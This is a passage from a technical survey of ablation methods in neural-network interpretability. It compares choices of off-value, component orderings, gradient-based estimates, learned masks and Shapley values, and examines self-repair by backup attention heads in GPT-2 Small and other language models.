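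The direction came from the replacement currents. Dhawan obtained them by first running the full model on the clip, so the currents near the decoder already reflected the direction the full model had computed, and they differed between leftward and rightward clips. Feeding them back in gave the decoder much of the answer, so the few connections left on had little to compute. This kind of off-value resembles the stored values discussed earlier because it includes the results of upstream computation.

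To fix this, Dhawan averaged the currents over separate clips that moved in three directions other than the one under test. This "held-out mean" is the same whatever the target clip shows. The sufficiency tests compared only zeros and same-clip means, so they do not show how small a passing set would be with held-out means.

The leak distorted tests of single connections much less. Dhawan ablated each connection separately with both kinds of mean, for two behaviours. The lists of the 20 most important connections from the two kinds of mean had about 16 members in common. A leaking value can help at only one place when one connection is off, but it helps almost everywhere when 600 are off.

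Li and Janson's definitions would have made the problem predictable. They call an ablation "total" if the off-value is statistically independent of the input, and "partial" otherwise. Same-clip means and resampling from a paired prompt are both partial. The athlete example shows this for resampling, because a model with no information would guess the right sport a third of the time. The model can be wrong every time only if the off-values depend on the right answer, which they do here because they always come from a different sport.

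A forward sweep should therefore include checks of whether v(∅) differs from chance and whether a passing set connects the input to the output. Neither check is conclusive, since a leak may affect the output only once a few components are active, and a set can contain a path that it doesn't use.

### Fitting the off-value

Optimal ablation starts from a question about importance: how well could the model have performed without this component? The answer should exclude damage that a better replacement would have avoided. Li and Janson prove that their constant does at least as well as any total ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a:

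```
g(a) = E[L(M(X; c = a), M(X))]
```

Suppose another method draws its off-value A at random, independently of the input. Its average loss is then E[g(A)]. By definition, g(a*) is the smallest value of g, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value, so g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)]. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which A is constant. The proof doesn't cover paired resampling, where the off-value depends on the input.

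Neither A nor the constant a* contains information about the input, so the difference E[g(A)] − g(a*) measures the damage that the other method adds through spoofing. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve the value by gradient descent.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small's 156 attention heads and MLPs, using the "Mary and John" task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under random resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation was avoidable. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also closer to paired resampling's (a rank correlation of 0.907) than the rankings from zero ablation (0.590) or mean ablation (0.825).

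The choice of value also had a large effect on circuits, where most of the network is off. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each method. The loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with paired resampling, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random resampling.

Optimal constants also made the hand-built circuit from Wang and colleagues look better. With other off-values, a search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the hand-built circuit contained the important parts and that its poor scores came from spoofing.

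Causal tracing normally damages the subject of a sentence with random noise, which ablates it only partially because the original signal is still present. Li and Janson used a fitted constant instead. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in normal runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Restoring five attention layers near the end of the prompt then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, but at most 20.2% with noise. Restoring middle layers recovered less with the constant than with noise, so the effect was more sharply localized with the constant.

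The main objection to a fitted constant is that it may help the ablated network do something the full network never does. It can encode facts about the task, such as that the answer is a name, though not which name is right in a particular prompt. It can also put later layers into a state in which an unused path starts to work. For example, one component might always suppress a head that could identify the right name. If fitting sets the suppressor to a harmless value, the head will pass a sufficiency test even though the full model never relies on it.

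Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may elicit mechanisms the model did not previously use. They think a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the duplication would waste capacity. This reply is stronger for a single component than for a forward sweep. Switching off one attention head in GPT-2 Small requires fitting 64 numbers, while switching off all the model's heads and MLPs requires about 18,000. Testing the constants on new prompts guards against memorising the old ones, but not against activating an unused mechanism. A nonsense task, like the one in the replication of the weight-sparse circuits, would check for this more directly.

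Li and Janson fit the constants that replace ablated components to match the full model's predictions, so the fit doesn't reward an ablated network for outperforming the full model. Mueller and colleagues fit theirs to the right answers in the task dataset, which rewards correcting the full model's mistakes. They also compute each component's constant in advance, with only that component ablated. A constant that works best with every other component on may work poorly at the start of a forward sweep, when almost everything is off. Li and Janson instead adjust the constants during the search, because the best values change with the circuit.

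### What a comparison across off-values can settle

Repeating a test with several off-values can show that the result doesn't depend on which one is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learned from examples to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 became 7. It ablated the heads it had linked to this behavior in three ways: with zeros, with means over ordinary sums, and with values from a matching ordinary sum. Each time, the model gave the ordinary answer in 100% of cases. Spoofing is unlikely to explain why three such different replacements all led to correct arithmetic.

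Comparing off-values can also reveal a result that only one of them produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values, but in none with means. With zeros it was small, and it reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from specialisation.

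The off-value can also affect a sweep by changing the priority order. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by single ablations, and the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. Dhawan found that gradient estimates made for zero ablation still identified most of the connections that were important under held-out means, but their rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.126, compared with 0.872 for estimates made for held-out means. A researcher who ranks components with one off-value and sweeps with another may therefore start with roughly the right components but order the rest almost arbitrarily.

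Comparing off-values cannot identify a neutral one, because a neutral value may not exist. Li and Janson point out that the components of a network are almost completely determined by one another, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that never occurred in training. If zeros, means and resampled values all give the same result, that result holds under three kinds of disturbance, but all three could still share a side effect.

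Comparing two circuits also cannot show which is the real one if each is the answer to a different question. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit together with the source of the replacement values. On that view, a circuit found with zeros and a different one found with means can both be right. Miller and colleagues warn that a search method may score badly against a published circuit only because the researchers who found that circuit used a different off-value.

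## Which order to switch components in

Two researchers who use the same off-value can still get different results if they switch components in different orders, because the order determines which sets of components a sweep measures. Researchers usually rank the components once and keep that ranking throughout. But a component's effect depends on which others are on, so the ranking may be out of date after the first step. Researchers can instead rerank the remaining components after every step, but this takes far more runs and introduces errors of its own.

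### Ranking once and ranking again

Suppose a researcher prunes the toy network by ranking components by the drop each causes when removed alone, then removing them from smallest drop to largest. With ties broken alphabetically, this gives the fixed order C, D, E, A, B.

| Step | Fixed ranking removes | Score | Re-ranking removes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | none | 10 |
| 1 | C | 10 | C | 10 |
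| 2 | D | 6 | E | 8 |
| 3 | E | 4 | A | 4 |
| 4 | A | 0 | B | 4 |
| 5 | B | 0 | D | 0 |

The fixed ranking loses 4 points at step 2, because removing D was harmless only while C was on. Re-ranking after step 1 shows that D now matters, so the search removes E instead. With a threshold of 10, the re-ranked search stops after removing C and leaves {A, B, D, E}, a minimal sufficient set.

Re-ranking this way is a greedy search, and it can fail too. Starting from the empty set, it adds C, which gains 4 points, and then E, which gains 2 more, bringing the score to 6. Adding A, B or D alone then doesn't raise the score, so a search that stops when no single addition helps misses the 4 points that A and B contribute together.

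Greedy removal has a different weakness. Suppose a behaviour survives if X is on, or if Y and Z are both on. Removing any one of the three preserves the behaviour, so the search could remove any of them first. If it removes X first, it must keep both Y and Z, whereas greedy addition would find at its first step that X is enough.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Even one ablation per component can be too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, because they treat each neuron at each token as a separate component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

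```
estimated effect of c = (c(x′) − c(x)) · ∂v/∂c
```

Here c(x) is the component's output on the normal prompt x, c(x′) is its output on an altered prompt x′, and ∂v/∂c is the slope of the metric v with respect to that output in the normal run. Two forward passes give the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the slopes, regardless of the number of components.

The estimate is accurate only if the metric changes in a nearly straight line between the two outputs. Attention often breaks this condition. A token's key is the vector that determines how strongly other tokens attend to it. When a single key changes, the attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. If the curve's input falls from 8 to −8, the attention weight drops from almost 1 to almost 0, but the estimated drop is only 0.005 because the curve is nearly flat at 8.

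A second error arises when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.025, one twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct both errors in a version they call AtP*. For keys and queries, it computes the change in attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It repeats the backward pass once per layer to disrupt the cancellation, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. On one pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the first correction.

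Researchers use gradient estimates to rank the components, then measure the effects of the highest-ranked ones by ablating them. To check for important components that the ranking missed, they ablate random groups of the low-ranked ones. This could also reveal a pair of components that matters only when both are ablated, which neither gradients nor single ablations detect. If each group contained half of the low-ranked components, about a quarter of the groups would include both members of a given pair.

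### Learning a mask

Learning a mask avoids a fixed order by adjusting all the components together. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0 is equivalent to zero ablation. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to maximize the probability of the correct text while the model's weights stay fixed.

A gate may stay open only because closing it makes no difference. To detect this, the researchers first fit the gates without pressure, then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with mild pressure to open and once with mild pressure to close. A head that stays on under pressure to close is "facilitating", and one that stays off under pressure to open is "interfering", which corresponds to a suppressor. If the gate opens under one pressure and closes under the other, the head is "irrelevant".

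Nam and colleagues tested the labels by switching heads off in order of their scores. The probability of the right text fell when they switched off facilitating heads, barely changed for irrelevant ones and rose for interfering ones.

However, the labels varied greatly between runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for a syntax task in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4% were in all ten. For maths, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because a mask for the toy network could keep C in one run and D in the next. A head's score from one run is therefore weak evidence about its importance, and researchers should report how often the result recurs across runs.

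The table compares the costs on one batch of prompts.

| Method | Runs for n components | Runs for GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each component once | n + 1 | 385 | Misses components with a backup |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward | Also misses effects where the slope is misleading |
| AtP* | Up to 4 forward, 1 backward plus 1 per layer | Up to 4 forward, 25 backward | Still misses most components with a backup |
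| Greedy re-ranking | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 73,920 | Can stall or take a bad early step |
| Learned mask | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step | Depends on the number of steps | Keeps different components in different runs |

### Suppressors and scores above 100%

If the toy network also has a suppressor, F, that lowers the score by 3 whenever it is on, the full network scores 7. A forward sweep in the order A, B, C, D, E, F gives scores of 0, 0, 4, 8, 8, 10 and 7. The peak is 10, or 143% of the full network's score. The set at the peak performs the task better than the full network, but it is a worse description of the network because it leaves out F.

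Removing F raises the score by 3. F therefore comes last if we rank components by signed effect, but third, after A and B, if we rank them by the size of the effect alone.

| Ranking | Order | Scores from zero steps to six | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect | A, B, E, C, D, F | 0, 0, 4, 6, 10, 10, 7 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| By size | A, B, F, E, C, D | 0, 0, 4, 1, 3, 7, 7 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

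The signed ranking, which adds F last, does better on both measures here. CPR is higher when scores are higher, and F lowers the score. CMD measures distance from the full network's score of 7, and adding F moves the score away from 7 until the other components have raised it above 7.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed the same problem with connections in real models. The benchmark's standard method ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. They found that ranking by absolute score can select too many harmful connections, so they filled a set share of the circuit with the most helpful connections and chose the rest by absolute score. On validation data, this improved CMD for three of six model-task combinations. For the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small, CMD fell from 0.041 to 0.022.

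Scores can exceed 100% by far more than they did in the toy network. On the same task in Gemma 2, the standard method had a CPR of 5.6, so its circuits averaged more than five times the full model's score across all sizes. This could be because the model has strong suppressors or because the full model barely outscores the empty one.

The sign of a connection's score can also be unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues estimated the scores on ten samples of prompts, and 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 Small had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others. For a multiple-choice task in Qwen 2.5, the figure was 6.5%. Keeping only connections with a consistent sign improved CPR in all six validation comparisons, but it made CMD much worse in several of them.

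They also replaced greedy selection with integer programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of connections. The totals rose considerably, but faithfulness improved only modestly. They attribute the modest improvement to a gap between the estimated scores and the connections' true importance. Adding up scores treats each connection as if it contributed separately, so even perfect single-connection scores could not represent AND and OR combinations.

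### Pruning one connection at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues tests every connection once, always in the network as it stands at that moment:

1. Start with every connection on, and sort the components from output to input.
2. Take the next component and go through the connections that feed into it, starting with those from later layers.
3. Switch one connection off by giving it the value it has on an altered prompt. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ.
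4. If the divergence rises by less than a tolerance τ, leave the connection off. Otherwise, switch it back on.
5. Continue until every connection has had its test.

With a tolerance of 1 point, this method goes through the toy network's components from E back to A and drops only D. It avoids the fixed ranking's mistake because it tests C after D is already off. It also needs five tests, compared with up to 15 for full re-ranking.

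On the "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" task in GPT-2 Small, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The order still affects the result. Testing from A to E would drop C and keep D. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which testing a component's inputs in a different order changed their results. The tolerance also applies to each removal separately, so 1,000 removals that each add slightly less than τ can raise the divergence by nearly 1,000τ. The procedure usually keeps suppressors, because removing one moves the predictions away from the full model's, even if the predictions improve.

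Pruning with a strict tolerance also keeps components that contribute little. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, pruned small transformers by removing directions in the weights that didn't affect performance. The remaining circuits included some directions that raised accuracy only slightly, by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

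### Adding first, then pruning

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) combined addition and removal in *LAWFUL*. They studied a transformer that converts recordings of a person's movements into the signal a radar would produce. The Doppler law predicts how that signal changes if the person moves faster or slower, and their metric measures how closely the model follows the law. The intact model scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect.

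To test a set, they ran the model on the original recording but gave the set's components their activations from a run in which the speed was different. A sufficient set should make the model respond as if the speed had changed everywhere. The search works as follows:

1. Start with no components and a target of 30% of the intact model's score.
2. Add the component that improves the score most, and repeat until the set reaches the target.
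3. Try to remove the components added for this target, going through them in eight random orders, and keep the smallest set that still reaches it.
4. Raise the target by 10 percentage points and continue from that set, up to 90%.
5. Afterwards, test necessity by giving the changed activations to every component outside the set.

Three of the model's 18 components met the targets up to 50%, and nine recovered 91% of the intact score. When the changed activations reached only the other nine, the model no longer responded as the law predicts. The search had selected the first nine only for sufficiency, so their passing the necessity test is stronger evidence than if it had also selected for necessity.

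In the toy network, the search adds C and E early and then needs more than 6 points. Because it keeps adding components even when none helps, it gets past the point where ordinary greedy addition stalls. If it adds D before A and B, pruning removes D. But at a target of 70%, the search returns {A, B, C, E} although {A, B, C} scores 8, because it cannot remove E after adding it for an earlier target.

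Seven of the nine components in the radar model's circuit are in its second half, which processes changes over time. This may reflect how the model works, since speed is a change over time. It may also reflect the test, which favours late components because it inserts stored activations.

Chen, Parker and Arora also repeated the tests with activations from unrelated parts of the recordings. The nine components then failed the sufficiency test badly, so the result depends on what the activations contain, not only on where they are inserted. This control does not show that these nine components are better than another nine, which would require comparing different sets.

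### A proof that favours forward selection

*Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2020) proves that greedy addition can find small, accurate networks inside large ones. The proof covers two-layer networks whose output is the average of their neurons' outputs. At each step, the search adds the neuron that lowers the prediction error most. After n steps, the error exceeds that of the best weighted average of all the neurons by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. If the large network can fit the training data even after small changes to the labels, the error itself shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Greedy removal has no such guarantee on its error.

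This does not show that forward sweeps are better than backward ones, because the search may choose the same neuron repeatedly. In one of their examples, a network must output 0 on one input and 1 on another. One neuron outputs −0.5 and 1, and a second outputs 2 and 1. Choosing the first neuron four times and the second once gives the right answer:

```
(4 · (−0.5, 1) + 1 · (2, 1)) / 5 = (0, 1)
```

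Choosing each neuron once gives (0.75, 1), which is wrong on the first input. Choosing a neuron more than once gives it more weight, whereas a sweep can only switch a component on or off. Averaging also shrinks each neuron's contribution as the set grows, while an ablation sweep leaves the components' weights unchanged.

Ye and colleagues also compared the two directions on image classifiers. Forward selection was more accurate by 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points with a similar amount of computation. But they retrained the networks after pruning, so this comparison doesn't apply directly to sweeps either.

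### Averaging over every order

Averaging over all possible orders removes the need to choose one. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, is a component's average contribution when it is switched on, taken over all n! orders:

```
φ(c) = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S)]
```

Here S is the set of components that come before c in the order. The values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so they divide the network's whole score among its components.

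In the original toy network, every component has a Shapley value of 2. A adds 4 points only when B comes before it, and C adds 4 only when D comes after it. Each condition holds in half of the orders. E always adds 2. Because the Shapley value is an average over all orders, it doesn't distinguish a component that needs a partner (A) from one that has a backup (C) or one that works alone (E). Averaging separately for each position in the order shows the difference.

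| Component | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C or D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Switching a component on first shows the effect of adding it to the empty network, and switching it on last shows the effect of removing it from the full one. Researchers normally rank single components by one of these two effects. The Shapley value averages a component's effect over all positions in the order.

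Exact Shapley values require the scores of all 2ⁿ sets, so for any large network researchers would have to sample orders. Sampling 1,000 orders of GPT-2 Medium's heads would take about 383,000 runs. Most heads would be off in many of those runs, so the average would depend heavily on the off-value.

### Controls for a ranking

Researchers should rank components on one set of prompts and run the sweep on another, because a component can rank highly through measurement error alone. Suppose 384 heads have no effect, and each measurement contains random error. The highest-ranked head will still appear to have an effect about three standard errors above zero, but its expected effect on fresh prompts is zero.

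A sweep also needs random orders for comparison, and a few are not enough. If there are only five, an uninformative ranking has a one in six chance of beating them all at any given step. Lowering that chance to one in 20 takes 19 random orders.

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, shows why random error is not the only concern. Saha Roy studied Qwen3-14B as it read hospital discharge summaries and chose from 5,651 diagnosis codes. The model writes a code one character at a time, and the first letter indicates a broad clinical area. Saha Roy replaced an individual attention head's output with that head's mean output and measured the resulting drop in the model's preference for the character it had written.

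Saha Roy applied the same procedure at positions in ordinary prose as a null case, with a random letter as the target. The model was not choosing a code there, yet 309 of its 1,600 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one. The test corrected for the number of heads, so chance cannot explain so many results. These heads affect the model's scores for letters, but the effect has nothing to do with choosing a diagnosis.

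Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect in the null case from its effect on real decisions. When one half of the null positions served as the baseline for the other half, no head had a significant effect. This shows that the corrected procedure does not detect effects where none exist, but it cannot show that every remaining effect is specific to diagnosis.

Saha Roy then tested the heads with the largest corrected effects on the first letter of a code, using random sets of equal size and the lowest-ranked heads for comparison. The sufficiency test involved inserting the heads' outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary and measuring how much of the original choice returned.

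| Heads | Preference lost when removed: 8 heads | Preference lost when removed: 100 heads | Choice restored: 8 heads | Choice restored: 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.62 | 1.60 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.36 | 1.57 | −0.28 | −0.33 |

A loss above 1 means that the model came to prefer a different letter. Removing the 100 lowest-ranked heads did almost as much damage as removing the 100 highest-ranked ones. Saha Roy attributes this to the larger group including heads with big general effects. The correction would push such heads down the ranking, because they also matter in the null case. The necessity test could not distinguish the two groups at this size, but the sufficiency test separated them clearly. Comparing the top heads only with random sets would have hidden the necessity test's failure.

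The random sets matched the top heads in number but not in layer. Of the top 40 heads for the first letter, none was in the model's first 12 layers, where a random set of 40 would average 12, and 24 were in layers 24 to 31, where a random set would average eight. Part of the difference between top and random heads may therefore come from their layers. A stricter control would replace each top head with a random head from the same layer, since in Llama-3.1-70B the choice of layers strongly affected how much damage a removal did.

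Saha Roy also ranked heads on development data and tested them on new legal documents and programming tasks. The top heads restored more of the model's choices than random sets of heads did, by 0.43 on the documents and 0.35 on the programming tasks. The top heads' effects therefore carry over to new examples, even outside medicine.

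## Whether a component that can be removed without harm was unimportant

Many backward sweeps begin with a plateau, where switching off the first components barely changes the score. Those components may still have mattered while they were on. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of the heads that contribute most to the answer on the "Mary and John" prompt.

Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and named them name movers. They also found eight backup heads that do more of this copying when the name movers are off. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the damage from setting each group's outputs to zero.

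| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when each head goes off alone | Drop when they go off together | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.57 |
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

At a logit difference of 2.57, "Mary" is about 13 times as probable as "John". This ratio falls to about 10 when the main heads are removed, and to 3.6 when all 11 heads are removed. Each group looks nearly dispensable when removed alone, but removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

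The heads' direct contributions explain the gap. A direct contribution is what a head's output adds to the logit difference without passing through later layers. In the intact network, the main heads contribute 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. With the main heads off, the backups contribute 1.68 and the others 0.39. The backups replace 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other heads replace about as much because their combined contribution no longer counts against the right name.

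The main heads' direct contribution is nine times as large as the drop that removing them causes. The small drop shows that the network can pick the right name without them, but it is a poor measure of what they did while they were on.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the short history of research on this kind of compensation, which researchers call self-repair. After Wang and colleagues described the backup heads in 2022, McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in the most systematic study, attributed part of the repair to layer normalisation, which rescales what remains after an ablation. They attributed another part to a few neurons that normally erase an earlier head's output but erase less when that head is off. They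 concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Causes that ablation misses

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the theory of causation behind ablation. In the version the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests the second condition. The test fails under overdetermination, when several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. C and D in the toy network are an example, since either one provides the same 4 points.

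Philosophers distinguish this from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had failed. Suppose a hospital runs on mains electricity and has a generator that starts during power cuts. If the mains are cut, the lights stay on, even though the mains had been powering them. They also stay on if the generator is removed on an ordinary day, or if a chair is removed. A single removal therefore gives the same result whether the thing removed is the active cause, its backup or an irrelevant object.

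The name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small fall between overdetermination and preemption. The backup heads already contribute while the main heads are on, as in overdetermination, but their contribution triples when the main heads are off, as in preemption.

Lewis held that one event can cause another through a chain of dependent steps, even if the second doesn't depend directly on the first. But Mueller argues that in neural networks, dependence at each step usually doesn't carry over to the whole chain. His example, which he credits to Ned Hall, is a boulder that rolls toward a hiker. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Self-repair has the same structure. Removing the main heads raises the backups' output, and the right answer then depends on that output, yet the removal hardly affects the answer.

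One remedy is to measure a component's effect on later components as well as on the output. Mueller tried this on a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One feature in the circuit promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit contained nothing that fed into it. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the metric, he found earlier features that detected numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. But searching for every such local effect would return far too many components to interpret.

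### Removing the main heads first

Conditional co-ablation, published in July 2026, looks for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once with a chosen main set off. Let z be the network's logits, with subscripts for whatever is off. The score of a candidate u, given a main set M, is:

```
growth(u) = size(z_M − z_{M,u}) − size(z − z_u)
```

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that is equal for every token has zero variance, which is appropriate because it doesn't affect the probabilities.

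The toy network shows why the subtraction matters, using drops in score in place of logits. Let C be the main set. With C off, removing any one of A, B or D lowers the score by 4 points, so the three look equally important. With C on, removing A or B still lowers the score by 4 points but removing D doesn't change it, so turning C off increases only D's effect.

The paper also proves that some backups are undetectable if researchers measure components one at a time in the intact network. The proof uses an invented network with this output:

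```
output = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w
```

Here w is a push toward the right answer, q is 1 when the main set is on and 0 when it is off, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. Another component also has an activation of 1 but does not affect the output. While the main set is on, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so the backup and the irrelevant component both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect. Their activations are also equal, so any ranking based on these three quantities must tie them. With the main set off, the bracket equals b, and removing the backup eliminates the whole push.

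The proof doesn't cover measures that relate components to each other or use knowledge of the task. Two such measures separated backup heads from other heads well in GPT-2 Small. Each measure's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes varied with those of the main heads scored 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name scored 0.96. The intact network therefore contains evidence of its backups that the usual single-component scores don't reflect.

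A second result explains what the growth in an effect consists of. The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus their separate effects. It is 4 for C and D, whose joint removal costs 4 points although neither costs anything alone. It is −4 for A and B, which cost 4 points each and only 4 together. Higher-order interactions are whatever remains after subtracting all the smaller ones. When the main set M goes off, the change in u's effect on the logits is:

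```
effect of u with M off − effect of u with M on
    = sum of interaction(R and u) over every non-empty subset R of M
```

With three main heads, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Conditional co-ablation measures the total without computing each term, though it can't reveal terms that cancel each other out. For the 141 candidate heads, it took 283 runs and scored 0.941. Computing only the pairs took 567 runs and scored 0.927, so the higher-order terms added little here.

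On the intact network, the best single-component measurement, a gradient estimate, scored 0.665. Measuring effects after the main heads were off scored 0.758. This result depended on which heads were removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the main heads in damage, overall effect on the output and depth. Removing the 16 closest matches instead gave an average score of about 0.40.

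Even so, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups. The other four could be mistakes, or they could be among the unlabelled heads that supplied half of the compensation. To test this, the researchers turned off the main heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs to stop them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead and 0.27 when they held random heads. Much of the compensation therefore came from heads in the top eight.

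The evidence that these heads complete the circuit is weaker. Incompleteness is the gap between the drop in the circuit's score and the drop in the full network's score when the main heads are switched off. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup, so a small gap doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

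Results beyond this circuit are also modest. In twelve tests with four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was 0.12. In eight other models, removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random ones every time, but removing heads chosen by a gradient method did about as much on average. The researcher has to supply the main set, and only the GPT-2 Small circuit has labelled backups to check the method against.

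### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues offered a different explanation in October 2026. Deleting a component shows the network in only two states, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that responds in proportion to the signal it receives. They therefore weakened the signal in steps.

They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set each core neuron to a value a(λ), where λ is the "dose":

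```
a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · (a′ − a)
```

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and m is the midpoint between them. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it signals the opposite verdict.

Every ordinary ablation of the core applies some dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a complete reversal. On the false statement the dose is +2, so "removing" the neuron doubles its normal signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 if the mean is near 4. Resampling gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement the replacement comes from.

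At each dose, the researchers measured what a later unit contributed. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how much the preference for the right verdict fell. They propose that this contribution E follows a straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

```
E(λ) = own + γλ
```

The constant "own" is the contribution that remains when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ is the unit's response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if it is positive.

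For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the line on true statements is E = −1.78 − 1.16λ. The neuron lowers the preference for the right verdict by 2.94 in the normal network (λ = 1), by 1.78 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0) and by 0.62 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). Ablating the core would make this neuron appear to help, but on this account ablation only weakens the neuron's existing opposition to the right verdict.

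Of the 81 later units tested, 52 counterweights and 16 relays had a slope reliably different from zero. The researchers had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not apply to other units. A nonzero slope shows only that a unit responds, so to test whether the response is straight, they fitted lines to the results at three doses and predicted the results at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Curves through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the responses are smooth and nearly straight but measurably curved.

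The weights provide separate evidence. In each model, units tended to have steeper slopes when the direction they read more closely matched the direction the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The match didn't predict whether the slope was positive or negative.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small, taking two of the three main heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One was the third main head, which therefore partly compensates for the other two. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the seven heads they list as backups, five had reliable slopes and two did not respond measurably.

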